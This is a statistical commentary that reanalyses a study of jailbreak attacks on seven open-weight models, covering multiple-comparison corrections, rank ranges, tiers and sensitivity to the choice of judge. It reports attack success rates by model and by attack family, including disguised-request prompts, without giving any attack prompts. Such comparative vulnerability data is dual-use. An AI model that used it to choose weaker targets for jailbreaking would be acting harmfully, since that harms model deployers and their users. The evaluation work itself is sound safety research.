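*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* gives enough detail to check how well the data support its ranking of models. The researchers ran 250 prompts once on each of seven open-weight models, 50 from each of five attack families. A language model served as the main judge and labelled each response, and the researchers counted "harmful" and "partial" responses as successful attacks. Success rates ranged from 17.2% to 62.0% across the models.

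#### Correcting for 21 comparisons

Without correcting for multiple comparisons, the researchers found significant differences in 14 of 21 pairs, and recalculating the tests from the published rates gives the same 14. The Bonferroni correction lowers the p-value threshold to 0.05/21, or about 0.0024, and only nine pairs fall below it.

Holm's method is less strict and gives the same protection against false alarms. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/21, the next with 0.05/20, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Nine pairs also pass here. The tenth, Qwen2.5-7B against Llama-3.1-8B, has a p-value of 0.0046, just above its threshold of 0.0042.

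Every model received the same prompts, so a paired analysis of the individual responses would probably distinguish more pairs of models, but the published totals aren't enough to run one.

#### A range of ranks for each model

The corrected comparisons also give a range of possible ranks for each model, where rank 1 is the safest. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models that are significantly safer. Its worst is the total number of models minus the number that are significantly less safe. Because of the correction, the seven ranges should all contain the true ranks at once, with about 95% confidence.

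| Model | Success rate | Possible ranks | "Harmful" only | Rule-based judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 17.2% | 1 to 4 | 1.6% | 16.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.4% | 1 to 5 | 0.4% | 40.8% |
| Phi-4-14B | 20.0% | 1 to 6 | 2.8% | 11.2% |
| Gemma2-9B | 26.0% | 1 to 6 | 2.0% | 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.2% | 2 to 6 | 1.2% | 22.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.8% | 3 to 6 | 1.2% | 39.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.0% | 7 | 8.8% | 39.6% |

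Only Mistral-7B has a definite rank. Any of four models could be the safest, including Gemma2-9B, whose measured rate is almost nine points higher than that of Llama-3-8B.

A Bayesian analysis can express the same uncertainty as probabilities. Hardy and colleagues ranked the models separately in each draw from their fitted model and counted how often one ranked above another. For many pairs of neighbouring models, the probability that one ranked above the other was close to one half.

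#### Tiers

Tiers are often clearer than a full ranking. A boundary between two tiers is justified if every model above it differs significantly from every model below it. By that rule, the models in this study fall into two tiers, one containing only Mistral-7B and one containing the other six.

Gemma2-9B doesn't differ significantly from any of the other five models, so the six can't be split cleanly into a safer and a less safe half. They aren't all equally safe, though, because Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B differ significantly from each other. A note about such pairs can accompany the tiers. Models in the same tier may also differ by amounts that matter, since a small test would put almost every model in one tier.

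#### Ranking again under other choices

Sampling error is only part of the uncertainty, so the analyst should also repeat the ranking under every defensible choice of judge, attempt budget, attack mix and aggregation rule. In this study, Llama-3.1-8B ranks safest if only "harmful" responses count, second safest under the main measure, and least safe under a judge that detects refusal phrases.

The last of these rankings isn't defensible, because the rule-based judge missed refusals written with curly apostrophes. It counted at least 49 refusals by Llama-3.1-8B and 31 by Llama-3.2-3B as successful attacks. Removing them lowers the two rates to 21.2% and 27.2%, and Mistral-7B becomes the least safe model under all three measures.

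The grading also needs checking. The main judge was Phi-4, one of the seven models, so it graded its own responses. The researchers gave it only the first 500 characters of each response and, after seeing its results, decided to count partial answers. Using another judge could easily change the order of the six safer models.

The attack mix affects the bottom of the list less than the top. Attacks on Mistral-7B had the highest success rate in all five families, so it comes last under any weighting. Llama-3-8B has the lowest overall rate, but its rate on prompts that disguise the text of a request is the second highest, at 64%. That family has only 50 prompts, so most of the gaps between models are within sampling error, but a company that mainly expects such attacks has no good reason to prefer Llama-3-8B.

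Three judges, two attempt budgets and four attack mixes would give 24 rankings. For each pair of models, the analyst can report how many of the 24 put the first ahead. That count isn't a probability, because the rankings reuse the same responses and agreement in 20 of them may come from a single feature of the data. An analyst can also make the count as high as they like by adding variations of one favoured choice. It is best to fix the list of choices before looking at any results, and to report which choice is responsible when the order changes.
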